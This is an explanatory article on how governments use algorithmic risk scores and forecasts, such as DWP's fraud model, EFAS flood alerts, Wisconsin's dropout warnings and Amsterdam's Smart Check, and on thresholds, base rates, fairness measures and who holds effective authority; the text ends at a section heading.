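# Algorithmic prediction in public administration and early warning: when it informs human judgment and when it replaces it

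## Predictions in government and who acts on them

Public bodies often have to act before they know the facts. A benefits office pays an applicant before anyone has checked her story, and a flood service must decide whether to warn a town about rain that has not fallen yet. Algorithmic prediction in public administration means using a computer to make predictions in such cases. A *prediction* is an estimate of something not yet known, whether a future event such as a flood or a present fact such as an overpayment. A *score* is a prediction about one person or case, given as a number or a category.

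Both machine learning, in which software derives its formula from past cases, and fixed rules that officials write by hand can produce predictions. A handwritten rule does so when it uses an estimate in place of a finding. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) describes a Dutch example. Computers settle about 90% of the 11 million tax returns that citizens file each year, and fraud risk rules select the rest for an official to handle. A return that matches one of those rules may be honest, and nobody has checked it yet, so the rule is making a prediction. An automatic speeding fine involves no prediction, because it is based on a speed that the camera measured.

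### Data, prediction, threshold, action

Arguments about "the algorithm" tend to treat four steps as one. An agency obtains data, makes a prediction from them, compares the prediction with a *threshold*, and acts if the prediction is above it.

People who have just claimed Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age on low incomes, can ask for an advance if they cannot pay their bills until the first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) provided 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of December 2025, describes how it checks requests. A machine-learning model uses the details of the live claim to calculate the probability that a request is fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, the system flags requests with risk scores above a set threshold. It refers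 these to a DWP employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. The employee sees no score and does not know that the model made the referral. DWP also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) says there is "no automated decision making by the model", which is true of refusals. But it also reports that legitimate requests the model flagged take a median of one day longer than requests "that are approved automatically". A claimant whom no other fraud check catches may therefore be paid because her score was below the threshold, without any official making a decision.

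The European Flood Awareness System (EFAS) follows the same steps for rivers. It uses data that include forecasts from four weather models to simulate river flow. According to the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), it then predicts the total probability that a river will exceed its five-year return level, a flow it reaches about once in five years on average. Under ECMWF's user guide for version 5.6 of the system, scheduled for February 2026, a formal notification requires a probability of at least 50% and a flood forecast to start more than 48 hours but less than seven days ahead. The notification goes to the EFAS partner responsible for that river, and the national authorities decide separately what to tell the public.

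The figure of 50% reflects a choice as well as hydrology. The European Environment Agency's *EFAS Notifications* describes an older rule that instead required a persistent forecast, a river basin of at least 2,000 km² and at least one single-run forecast above the five-year level. For flash floods in small catchments, slides on the BROMA website give a threshold of 30%. The threshold is meant to limit *false alarms*, according to *European Flood Awareness System* (2019), a summary by the German environment agency Umweltbundesamt. A false alarm is a flag or warning for something that is not true or does not happen; a *miss* is a case or event that the system fails to flag. With the same forecasts, a lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. A more accurate model makes this trade-off less severe, but somebody still has to choose the balance.

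### From background information to automatic trigger

Agencies differ most in how they connect the prediction to the action. Ordered roughly by how little they leave to an official, the main arrangements are:

- Background information: a national flood service receives an EFAS notification and considers it alongside whatever else it knows.
- Ordering a queue: the model in DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* predicts from the words of a claimant's message whether it may indicate a risk of harm, so that case managers can answer urgent messages sooner.
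- A recommended result: a Home Office tool called IPIC proposes the next immigration action on a case, and a member of staff accepts or rejects it, by the department's own account in a document from the ICO, the British information regulator.
- A default that must be justified to change: Home Office staff have to explain why they reject one of the tool's recommendations and need not explain why they accept it, according to the campaign group Privacy International.
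- A binding result: an Australian tool for assessing older people's care needs went into use with no power for assessors to change its result.
- An automatic trigger: an earthquake alert slows trains before strong shaking arrives, at a threshold agreed in advance and with no further human decision.

In *advisory use*, an official sees the prediction and decides. In *binding use*, the system's result determines the decision, and the official may not change it. An *override* is the power to replace the system's result with another.

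IPIC appears twice because its classification depends on which detail one considers. The Home Office stresses that the tool "provides recommendations only", that it is not trained (it runs on fixed business rules) and that staff have no targets for accepting or rejecting its recommendations. All of that can be true even if one answer takes staff more work than the other. The DWP advances model is also hard to classify. It selects the people an employee will examine, but it neither advises her, since she never sees the score, nor binds her.

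### Who signs and whose view settles the result

The name on a decision shows who had the right to make it, but may not show whose view determined it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For government predictions, *effective authority* is a better term for the second.

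Their model has a superior who can overrule a subordinate whenever she likes. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where E is the probability that she has informed herself about the options. If she has, she picks her own favourite, worth B. If she has not, but the subordinate has (probability e), she approves his proposal, which on average is worth αB to her. The number α, between 0 and 1, expresses how well his preferences match hers, and g(E) is the cost of finding out for herself. His proposal therefore settles the matter in a share (1 − E)·e of cases, although she could have reversed every one. Suppose she looks properly into one case in ten and he always does his homework: he has effective authority over 90% of decisions and formal authority over none.

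An uninformed superior may approve a recommendation even if she isn't lazy, because she does better by approving it than by choosing blindly. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency make her more likely to approve, and both are common in a benefits office.

The subordinate in the paper is only partly like a score. He has a career and private interests, and much of the paper concerns how to encourage his initiative, none of which applies to software. The part about information does apply. E becomes the share of cases that the official works out for herself. The nearest thing to α is the fit between what the agency wants and the model's *proxy target*, the recorded quantity that a model is trained to predict in place of what the agency cares about. (The DWP model learned from the recorded outcomes of past requests for advances, which are only a close substitute for fraud.) On this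 reading, we learn little from a right to override until we know how often officials have the time and evidence to form their own view.

Lawyers quoted in Privacy International's complaint about IPIC say that officials sometimes accept its recommendations without giving reasons. These officials may have thought carefully about the case without recording why they agreed, but someone reading the file later cannot tell. DWP instead hides the score from its employees, so they have no recommendation to accept without thinking.

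### How discretion moved from caseworkers to designers

Long before governments used computers to score people, effective authority was often held by staff well below the officials with formal authority. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described public employees, such as welfare workers, police officers and teachers, who deal directly with citizens and have substantial discretion over benefits and sanctions. They have too little time and their rules do not fit every case, so they develop routines. Lipsky argued that these routines effectively become the policy. Chang and Brewer (2022) write that street-level staff are more likely than senior officials to affect citizens' lives, though senior officials may hold more formal authority.

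Discretion of this kind can lead to unfair treatment. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, describe how Dutch officials once awarded student grants. The officials knew many of the students personally and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They also gave a girl less than a boy, on the ground that she could sew her own clothes, and a department head who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. The argument for discretion is that policies have vague and conflicting aims and that people's situations vary. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that removing discretion imposes a rigid logic on situations that are unavoidably ambiguous.

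Bovens and Zouridis's account centers on the student grants office, which began using computers in the mid-1960s to store records and print decisions. Automating one step required standard categories in the step before it, so officers had less room for judgment each year. By the early 1980s they were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept what the computer proposed. Bovens and Zouridis call this stage a screen-level bureaucracy. After a new law in 1986, staff typed in forms, the computer decided, and a person assessed the application only if the student objected. When students began to enter their own data, the typists' jobs started to disappear too. The result was a system-level bureaucracy, in which the central figures are the people who design the software.

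In the second case, speeding fines, officials lost discretion. Before 1990 a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Under the camera system the fine was fixed, and the law no longer allowed that reduction.

In both cases, designers still had discretion over what vague legal terms meant and which databases to connect, and each choice applied to everyone at once. A legal error could therefore affect everyone too. An administrative court, for example, rejected the interpretation of the travel expense rules built into the student finance software. Bovens and Zouridis grant that the new arrangement removed the personal biases of individual officials, but they worry about accountability because writing the software had become a kind of lawmaking that parliament hardly supervised.

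In a 2020 follow-up, Zouridis and colleagues found that the pattern was spreading. Computers made 77% of Dutch child benefit decisions in 2014, and data analysts had joined system designers in having wide freedom without handling individual cases. Even where officials still decided, software increasingly determined which cases reached them. But the researchers also report that inspectors found strategic ways to protect their discretion from new systems, and that one Dutch study concluded frontline discretion had been hidden rather than moved. Formal authority had not shifted, because ministers and senior managers still had to approve each new application. The researchers limit their account to large "decision factories" for taxes, benefits and fines, and make no claim about schools or social work.

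Most of the automated decisions in these Dutch cases applied rules to recorded facts. Prediction gives designers the further power to set how probable fraud must be before an official looks at a case. It also brings back the problem of the unusual case. Research on "street-level algorithms", which *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises, points out that an official facing something new can reflect on it before deciding, whereas an algorithm can improve only after making the decision, from new data.

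### Predictions about people and predictions about hazards

Analysts can soon check a flood forecast against what happened. Gauges record river levels whether or not anyone issued a warning, so analysts can count misses as well as false alarms. After the winter 2023–24 floods in northern Germany, an assessment on PreventionWeb reviewed the 17 notifications EFAS had issued and found good performance overall, with room for improvement on some rivers. ECMWF has tested flash-flood thresholds from 0 to 100%, in steps of ten, against observed events.

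DWP does not measure fraud directly. Its fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a referral as correct if an employee then refused the payment. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports about 7,000 such refusals over three years. An honest claimant who could not produce the right document and gave up would count as a correct referral. The random control group gives an estimate of the *base rate*, the share of all requests that are fraudulent (as judged by the same employees). DWP says that the model is around three times as effective as this random selection, which suggests a *precision*, the share of flagged cases in which the prediction is right, of about three times the base rate. But 3% against 1% gives the same ratio as 60% against 20%, and the share of flagged requests that were flagged wrongly would be 97% in the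 first case and 40% in the second.

The time available also differs. EFAS formal notifications give a *lead time*, the interval between warning and event, of two to seven days. Flash floods allow less than two days, and earthquake alerts give only seconds. Forecasters can often wait for a better forecast, because skill rises as the event approaches, but waiting leaves less time to act. No physical event sets the deadline for a benefit claim, so the agency can stop and ask questions, but this delays payment to someone who applied because she needed money now.

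When an agency sets the threshold for an alert, who is harmed by a false alarm may matter most. A needless flood warning inconveniences a whole district, which would also suffer if a flood were missed. In fraud detection, a miss loses public money, while a false alarm delays one claimant and makes them search for documents, so the agency is weighing its own losses against someone else's. *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*, from the NAO, Britain's public spending watchdog, notes that the advances model referred claimants aged 45 and over and non-UK nationals too often, and that these groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence.

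When a prediction is about a person, that person can explain an odd-looking record, and the explanation may be better evidence than anything in the database. *Contestation*, meaning any way for an affected person or group to have a prediction, a decision or a whole system examined and changed, is therefore a source of information as well as a protection. A claimant who is refused an advance can appeal through the usual route, but DWP has no separate process for challenging the model, and the employee who refused her did not know that it was involved. Fraudsters, however, misrepresent their circumstances and would adapt if they knew what the model looked for, which is presumably why DWP withholds so much of its design. Flood services can publish their thresholds because rivers do not adapt to forecasts.

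These contrasts describe typical cases, but some predictions about people are more like hazard warnings. A case manager loses a few minutes when DWP's message model wrongly marks a message as urgent, but if the model misses an urgent message, the person who wrote it may come to harm.

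## Deciding whether a prediction would improve the decision

A school that learns a student may drop out is supposed to change what happens to that student, whereas a flood service cannot change the river it forecasts. The school therefore needs to know both which students are at risk and what would help them.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, use two imaginary policymakers to explain the difference between decisions that require knowing what causes an outcome and decisions that require only predicting it. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she has to find out whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. He only has to know how likely rain is, because his umbrella has no effect on the weather. Kleinberg and colleagues call umbrella-like decisions *prediction policy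 problems* and argue that governments face many of them.

In their notation Y is the outcome (rain), X₀ is the action, and π is the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing slightly more of the action is

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y)·(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term is the direct benefit of acting, which depends on Y, so estimating it requires a prediction of Y. The second term is the benefit of changing Y, and estimating it requires knowledge of cause and effect. The second term is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one doesn't affect the rain, and the first is zero for the rain dance, because dancing doesn't keep anyone dry. To use the formula, the policymaker must also know π, how much good the action does under each possible outcome. Most people know this about umbrellas, but a benefits office seldom knows it about a training course.

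Their real example is hip and knee replacement under Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it makes little sense for a patient who will soon die of something else. Kleinberg and colleagues used the past insurance claims of 65,395 patients to predict death between one and twelve months after surgery, then tested the model on another 32,695. About 4% of all patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest predicted risk. In their simulation, giving those operations to eligible patients at medium risk instead would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived, nearly four in five of those who lost their place. Whether that is a good trade depends on π, which the mortality model does not estimate.

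Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, doubt that umbrella problems are common. They report finding no case in which an agency could identify the best intervention without modeling causes. That test may be too strict, since an agency can improve on what it does now without finding the best option. But even a flood warning, which is about as close to an umbrella problem as government gets, raises the causal question of whether residents will leave when told to.

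### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) is a useful test case because it predicted well and researchers could follow the students for years. It began as a substitute for direct funding to struggling school districts. According to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, the state's education department asked for $20 million for these districts in 2011, but the governor refused and cut school funding by nearly $800 million. The department started piloting DEWS the next year.

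The system uses more than 40 facts about each middle school student. Some describe the student, such as test scores, attendance, disciplinary record, race, gender and family income, and others describe the student's surroundings, such as school size. Each year the department trains new models, which combine many decision trees, on the five most recent groups of students with known graduation results. The models estimate each student's probability of graduating from high school on time.

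Officials set the threshold at 78.5%, with a margin of about three percentage points on either side. Students who scored below this band were labeled high risk, those above it low risk, and those within it moderate risk. About 11% of students received the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one. Schools saw a list of names, each marked red, yellow or green. This was a loose form of advisory use, since the department recommended that schools attend to the red names first but did not require it, and staff had to log on to see the list. One superintendent told The Markup that schools were just given the data and told to figure it out.

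Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the scores of roughly 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they later graduated on time. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students did, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and just under 70% of the high-risk group. The scores had an AUC of 0.80, which means that for a random pair of students, one who graduated on time and one who did not, the scores rank the two correctly about 80% of the time. Students at every level graduated more often than their scores implied, but the scores still ranked them well.

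DEWS's red labels were unreliable even though it ranked students well. Because about 90% of students statewide graduate on time, most students labeled red did too. The Markup reports that nearly three quarters of the red labels were wrong, and that DEWS was wrong significantly more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White students.

Perdomo and colleagues, however, found that the scores were closer to the truth for non-White students. Among students with an actual 80% chance of graduating, White students had scores of around 0.35 and non-White students around 0.6. A school that started with the lowest scores would therefore reach these White students before non-White students at equal risk. Both findings can be right, because if more Black and Hispanic students get red labels in the first place, more of those who go on to graduate will have had one, even when each label is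 somewhat better founded.

To test whether the labels helped students, Perdomo and colleagues used a *regression discontinuity design*, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff. Students just on the red side of the cutoff are much like those just on the yellow side, apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff suggests that the label made a difference. Among 1,888 students very close to this cutoff, in districts that used the system, the red label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for the yellow label compared with green was 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1).

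An effect of five points would be large, about equal to the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. The data are also compatible with no effect. The Markup, working from the findings before publication, wrote that DEWS had no effect on the students it labeled high risk, a stronger claim than the estimate supports. The design also leaves out students far below the line, whom one would most expect a warning to help. Earlier randomized trials of similar systems are also inconclusive. In one, with 73 schools in three Midwestern states, chronic absence fell slightly after a year and the other outcomes did not change.

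#### What the school alone predicts

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed a score for each student. They trained one model on all the available data and a second only on data about schools and districts, and compared the 11% of students each ranked at highest risk. In the first model's group, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% in the second's. The second model identified at-risk students nearly as well because rich and poor families in Wisconsin live in different districts. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts.

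They also argue that the seven-point gap makes no practical difference. If tutoring or counseling adds five percentage points to the chances of anyone who is not already almost certain to graduate, then helping 100 students from either group yields five more graduates. The yields would differ if the help instead rescued one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate. The individual scores pick out 39 such students per hundred and the school-level model 32, so the yields would be about 4.9 and 4.0. However, the students the school-level model selects have better attendance and test scores, so they may be easier to help, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

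School-level targeting has a more obvious fault, as Perdomo and colleagues acknowledge, because it misses struggling students in successful districts. But it costs little, parents can understand it, and it suits remedies that can't be given to a single student, such as smaller classes. It is also close to what the department had asked for in 2011. Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could already tell who needed help, and that the hard part was finding help that worked. They warn against assuming that the same would be true in a place as different as New York City.

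In October 2023 the department removed the scores from school dashboards. Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, Black students at a high school near Milwaukee, had learned about DEWS from a reporter. Townsend thought the state should have used the statistics to improve the schools in high-risk areas, including the ones she had attended, instead of labeling their students.

### The case against predicting individuals

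Wang and colleagues think Wisconsin's difficulties are typical. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems that use machine learning to predict a future outcome for a person and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes handwritten rules and flood forecasts. Read strictly, it also excludes the British model for benefit advances, which estimates whether a request is fraudulent now. The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight consequential ones in detail, including tools for bail, child protection, hiring and school dropout.

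"Against Predictive Optimization" lists seven objections to basing decisions about people on predictions about their future. One is that an accurate prediction may not show which intervention would help. A student may be likely to leave school because she is moving to another city, and tutoring will not keep her. Another is that the model may predict the wrong thing. A health program that wanted to find the sickest patients predicted their medical costs, which are low for people who have trouble getting care. A model may also be inaccurate where conditions differ from those in the data used to build it. Some courts used a pretrial tool in places where violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the tool's original data, and detained too many people as a result.

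Prediction also has limits. A hospital model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, had a claimed AUC of at least 0.76, but an outside study measured it at 0.63. When two groups have different base rates, a score whose probabilities are accurate for both generally cannot give them equal rates of false alarms. Letting people contest a result takes staff time that the software was meant to save. Basing decisions on predictions can also create bad incentives. American officials once considered giving kidneys to the patients who would gain the most years of life from a transplant, but this would have rewarded younger patients for letting their kidneys fail.

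Wang and colleagues found evidence of every flaw in all eight cases, so they conclude that the developer or agency should bear the burden of proof, and that critics should not have to show the harm anew in each case. Their draft of February 2023 called such systems "presumptively illegitimate". In the journal version, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reworded the thesis to say that the systems fail by the standards of accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers advertise.

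The evidence in "Against Predictive Optimization" is uneven. For the life insurance tool, all seven entries in the paper's table rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, sometimes borrowed from a similar product. The paper also selected its eight cases for their importance, so they cannot show how often a more modest system would fail. But its conclusion is mostly about who has to produce the evidence, and that claim needs less support. The paper would require more evidence for a system that imposes a burden, such as detention, than for one that offers an opportunity, and more from a government than from a firm whose customers can go elsewhere.

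#### Compared with what?

People make these decisions badly too. Under existing practice, Dutch officials gave a girl a smaller grant because she could sew, and only a quite poor model would do worse. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who decide whether a defendant waits for trial in jail. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime while also reducing the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. One problem they identified is that judges treat irrelevant details as informative.

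Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, extended the comparison to regulation, medicine and education. They calculated the *marginal value of public funds*, the benefit to the public per dollar of net cost to the government, for an algorithm in each field. The value was infinite in every case, meaning that each algorithm produced benefits and paid for itself. They conclude that governments should spend much more on developing and carefully evaluating such tools, but not that governments should roll these algorithms out.

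Wang and colleagues would accept part of this. They write that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and they allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. They disagree about which alternatives to consider, and include simple written rules, lotteries among qualified applicants, and spending more so that there is less to ration. A model may do better than an overworked official but worse than one of these.

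How useful Wisconsin's dropout risk scores appear depends on what they are compared with. They were far better at finding future dropouts than picking students at random, but only slightly better than a list of troubled schools. Perdomo and colleagues did not compare them with the list a good counselor would have written unaided, which is the comparison needed to judge the scores against existing practice. Existing practice is a fair standard, but an agency can apply it only if it records what its staff decide before it introduces the model, and what happens to the people they pass over.

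### A better model or more places

Cash aid is closer to an umbrella problem than dropout prevention is. Money is useful to a poor household regardless of any prediction, so the main task is to find the poor. Aiken and colleagues (2022) studied whether phone and satellite data could do this in Togo. The main alternatives are paying everyone in the poorest districts, which misses poor people elsewhere, and surveying households, which takes time and money. These methods should be compared by how many poor households each leaves out. But a government can also reach missed households by enlarging the budget, and then it may not need a better method.

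Juan Carlos Perdomo, who also led the Wisconsin study, worked out when this is the better choice. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, defines the *prediction-access ratio* as the gain from serving slightly more people divided by the gain from predicting slightly better. In his simplest model, where the benefit of help varies from person to person along a bell curve, the ratio is

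γ/α

where α is the share of the population the program can serve and γ² is the share of the variation in benefit that the model explains. A program that serves 1% of people with a model that explains 4% of the variation has a ratio of 0.2/0.01, or 20. It should expand unless expanding costs more than 20 times as much as a comparable step in prediction. When places are that scarce, nearly anyone the model puts near the top of the list would benefit, so a second place does more good than a long search for the ideal recipient of the first.

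Many agencies instead aim to find the people in most trouble. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) measures success as the share of that group the agency screens. The paper tests this idea on German employment records covering 274,515 jobseekers. Its model explained about 15% of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, which is normal for predictions of this kind. About 15% of unemployment spells lasted more than a year, the German legal definition of long-term unemployment.

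Suppose an office registers 10,000 new jobseekers, of whom 1,500 will become long-term unemployed, and its staff can interview 1,000. They would meet 150 of the 1,500 if they chose at random, and 420 (28%) if they used the German model. With the same model and 2,500 interviews, they would meet 840 (56%). To reach 840 in only 1,000 interviews, they would need a model that was right about 84% of the people it selected, twice the present 42%. At an assumed €60 per interview, the extra 1,500 interviews would cost €90,000. The office should spend that sum on modeling instead only if doing so would bring that improvement, and nothing in the German results suggests that it would.

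Expanding capacity also helps more than improving the model when the steps are smaller. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues give a formula for the case where outcomes and errors both follow bell curves. With room for 10% of people and a model that explains 15% of the variation, a program would find about 23% of the worst-off group, somewhat below the real German figure. Raising the explained variation to 25% would increase this to about 29%, while raising capacity to 20% instead would increase it to about 40%. The prediction-access ratio is therefore about three, so the extra interviews are the better buy unless they cost more than three times as much as the improved model.

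Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe prediction as "a first and last-mile effort". In the first mile, an agency that now chooses more or less at random gains a great deal from even a crude model, provided it has some capacity to act on it. In the last mile, the model is already almost perfect and there are just enough places for everyone in need, so the few remaining mistakes are worth removing. Most public programs fall between these extremes. Even in the first mile, a very simple model may be enough. Using a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper instead of a more complex model lowered the share of people in need who were found by only 1–8%, depending on capacity.

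Both papers assume that the agency is providing something good, so a false alarm wastes a place but hurts no one. That assumption limits how widely their results apply in government. It fits an interview with a job counselor reasonably well, though identifying a jobseeker does not ensure that she gets a job. It does not fit a fraud check, because investigating twice as many benefit claims also delays more honest claimants. A more accurate model can reduce those delays, a benefit that this ratio does not count.

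## Testing a risk score on welfare claims

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker screens the application and passes it to an investigator if something looks wrong. The investigator can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and visit her home. Amsterdam hoped that a fraud-detection model called Smart Check would screen better than caseworkers, so that the city could investigate fewer applicants and reject a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted to avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

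Journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, and the city complied immediately. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine. Such a model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see which facts raised a score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's entry in its public register of algorithms, Smart Check had 15 inputs, including the applicant's housing situation, assets, income and earlier benefits. Gender and ethnic background were not among them. If an application scored above 0.56, one employee checked that it was worth investigating, a second investigated it and a third made the decision.

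### Where the labels come from

A model of this kind learns from *labels*, the recorded results of past cases. Smart Check's label was "investigation-worthy", a judgment by city staff, and the city admitted that staff could interpret the term subjectively. If caseworkers were quicker to suspect foreigners, the model would reproduce their suspicion.

Labelling a claim as fraud usually involves some judgment. DWP, the British benefits department, counts an overpayment as fraud if the claimant gave wrong or incomplete information and DWP suspects she did so deliberately, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). DWP also sometimes records a claimant error when someone fails to properly declare income from another benefit, even though its own records show that benefit. The auditors would call this official error. A model trained on DWP's categories would predict claimant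 error in cases where the department could have checked its own data.

Another problem is that only investigated claims have labels, and investigators did not choose those claims at random. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose two neighborhoods have 1,000 claims each, and 40 in each are wrong. Investigators check 400 random claims in the first and find 16 wrong, then check 100 random claims in the second and find 4 wrong. A model that treats every unchecked claim as correct will rate the first neighborhood as four times as risky as the second. A model trained only on the checked claims avoids this mistake, because 4% of them were wrong in both places. But if investigators check almost anyone in the first neighborhood and only the most suspicious cases in the second, a larger share of the checked claims in the second will be wrong, and this model will rate the second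 neighborhood as riskier. Selective labels can therefore bias a model in either direction, and analysts can't tell which from the training data alone.

More than half of Smart Check's training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy" because the city took them all from past investigations. The city's caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of the wider group of beneficiaries.

A model in use can make the problem worse. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) includes a diagram in which DWP feeds the outcome of each review back into its model. If staff review only flagged claims, the new labels will never include a wrong claim that the model missed. For Universal Credit advances, DWP avoids this with a control group that includes requests the model rated as low risk. Hiding the scores from employees also keeps the scores from influencing the labels.

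Rotterdam took fewer precautions with an earlier model. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) describes how the consulting firm Accenture built the model from 315 variables and trained it on known fraud cases. The variables included the claimant's neighborhood, enrollment in a language course, household composition, past partners and several facts related to motherhood. When Lighthouse Reports ran invented profiles through the model, a non-Dutch mother short of money scored among the riskiest, and her score rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. The city told the journalists that it had never tested whether the model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. It later stopped using the scores.

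Van Schie and her colleagues argue that the city could have foreseen this before it used the model, by reading the list of variables alongside the history of Dutch welfare policy. In their view, the software continued a much older suspicion of single and migrant mothers, which also appeared in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Reading a list of variables takes little time, and Rotterdam's would have raised obvious questions. But it is not a sufficient test, because the first version of Smart Check was biased against foreigners even though its short list of variables did not include nationality.

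### Base rates and thresholds

Suppose an agency has 100,000 claims, of which 4% are wrong. A model flags 60% of the 4,000 wrong claims, or 2,400, and 10% of the 96,000 correct ones, or 9,600. It flags 12,000 claims in total, so its precision is 2,400/12,000, or 20%. Four in five flagged claims are correct, even though the model clears 90% of all correct claims. It also misses 1,600 wrong claims.

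If staff instead checked 12,000 claims at random, they would find 480 wrong ones, so the model finds five times as many. Its overall accuracy is much less useful as a measure, because the model classifies 88.8% of claims correctly while a rule that flagged nobody would get 96% right.

The general formula is

precision = b·h / (b·h + (1 − b)·f)

where b is the base rate, h is the share of wrong claims that the model flags, and f is the *false-alarm rate*, the share of right claims that it flags. Moving the threshold changes h and f together. The base rate depends on the claims and not on the model, but it affects precision just as much. The second and third rows below use invented but plausible values for a stricter and a looser threshold. The last two keep the original h and f and change only the base rate.

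| Case | Claims flagged | Wrong claims among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: b = 4%, h = 60%, f = 10% | 12,000 | 2,400 | 20% |
| Stricter threshold: h = 40%, f = 4% | 5,440 | 1,600 | 29% |
| Looser threshold: h = 80%, f = 25% | 27,200 | 3,200 | 12% |
| Lower base rate: b = 1% | 10,500 | 600 | 6% |
| Higher base rate: b = 50% | 35,000 | 30,000 | 86% |

When an agency sets a threshold, it should look at the extra cases each step adds. Moving from the strict threshold to the original one adds 6,560 checks, of which 800 (12%) find something wrong. Moving on to the loose threshold adds another 15,200 checks and finds another 800 wrong claims, about 5%. That is barely better than picking claims at random, although the average precision across all checks still looks respectable at 12%.

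The row for a base rate of 50% shows why a test on past investigations can mislead. When half the cases are wrong, 86% of the claims this model flags are actually wrong, but that share drops to 20% on ordinary claims. Base rates also change over time. DWP overpaid 9.7% of Universal Credit spending in 2024–25 and 8.5% a year later, a fall the auditors attribute mostly to less fraud over earnings. If h and f stay the same, precision falls as wrong claims become rarer.

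### Four ways to compare two groups

Lighthouse Reports published results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the first version of Smart Check:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-alarm rate: wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
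| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the fourth because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. All four measures describe the same model correctly. Their results differ because the base rates differed. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47% of the Dutch applicants.

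A smaller example shows how this happens. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 40 wrong applications in A and 20 in B. A model flags 60% of the wrong applications and 10% of the right ones in both groups. In A it flags 24 wrong and 6 right, so its precision is 80%. In B it flags 12 wrong and 8 right, so its precision is 60%. The model treats honest applicants the same in both groups, but a flagged application is less likely to be wrong in B because fewer applications there are wrong.

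An agency could also make the precision equal, but only by catching different shares of wrong applications in the two groups. To lower A's precision to 60% while still flagging 6 right applications, the model would have to flag only 9 of A's 40 wrong ones. It would then catch 22.5% of wrong applications in A and 60% in B. So when base rates differ, a useful model cannot have the same false-alarm rate, the same precision and the same share of wrong applications caught in both groups unless it is perfect, flagging every wrong application and no right ones.

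Amsterdam chose the measure in the second row, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. Being investigated without cause is harmful, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the measure in the fourth row as too narrowly concerned with efficiency. The choice is reasonable, but oddly, two groups can score equally on this measure while honest people in one face a greater risk. If the model wrongly flagged 6 people in each group, it would flag 6 of the 60 honest people in A but 6 of the 80 in B.

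### Smart Check before and during the pilot

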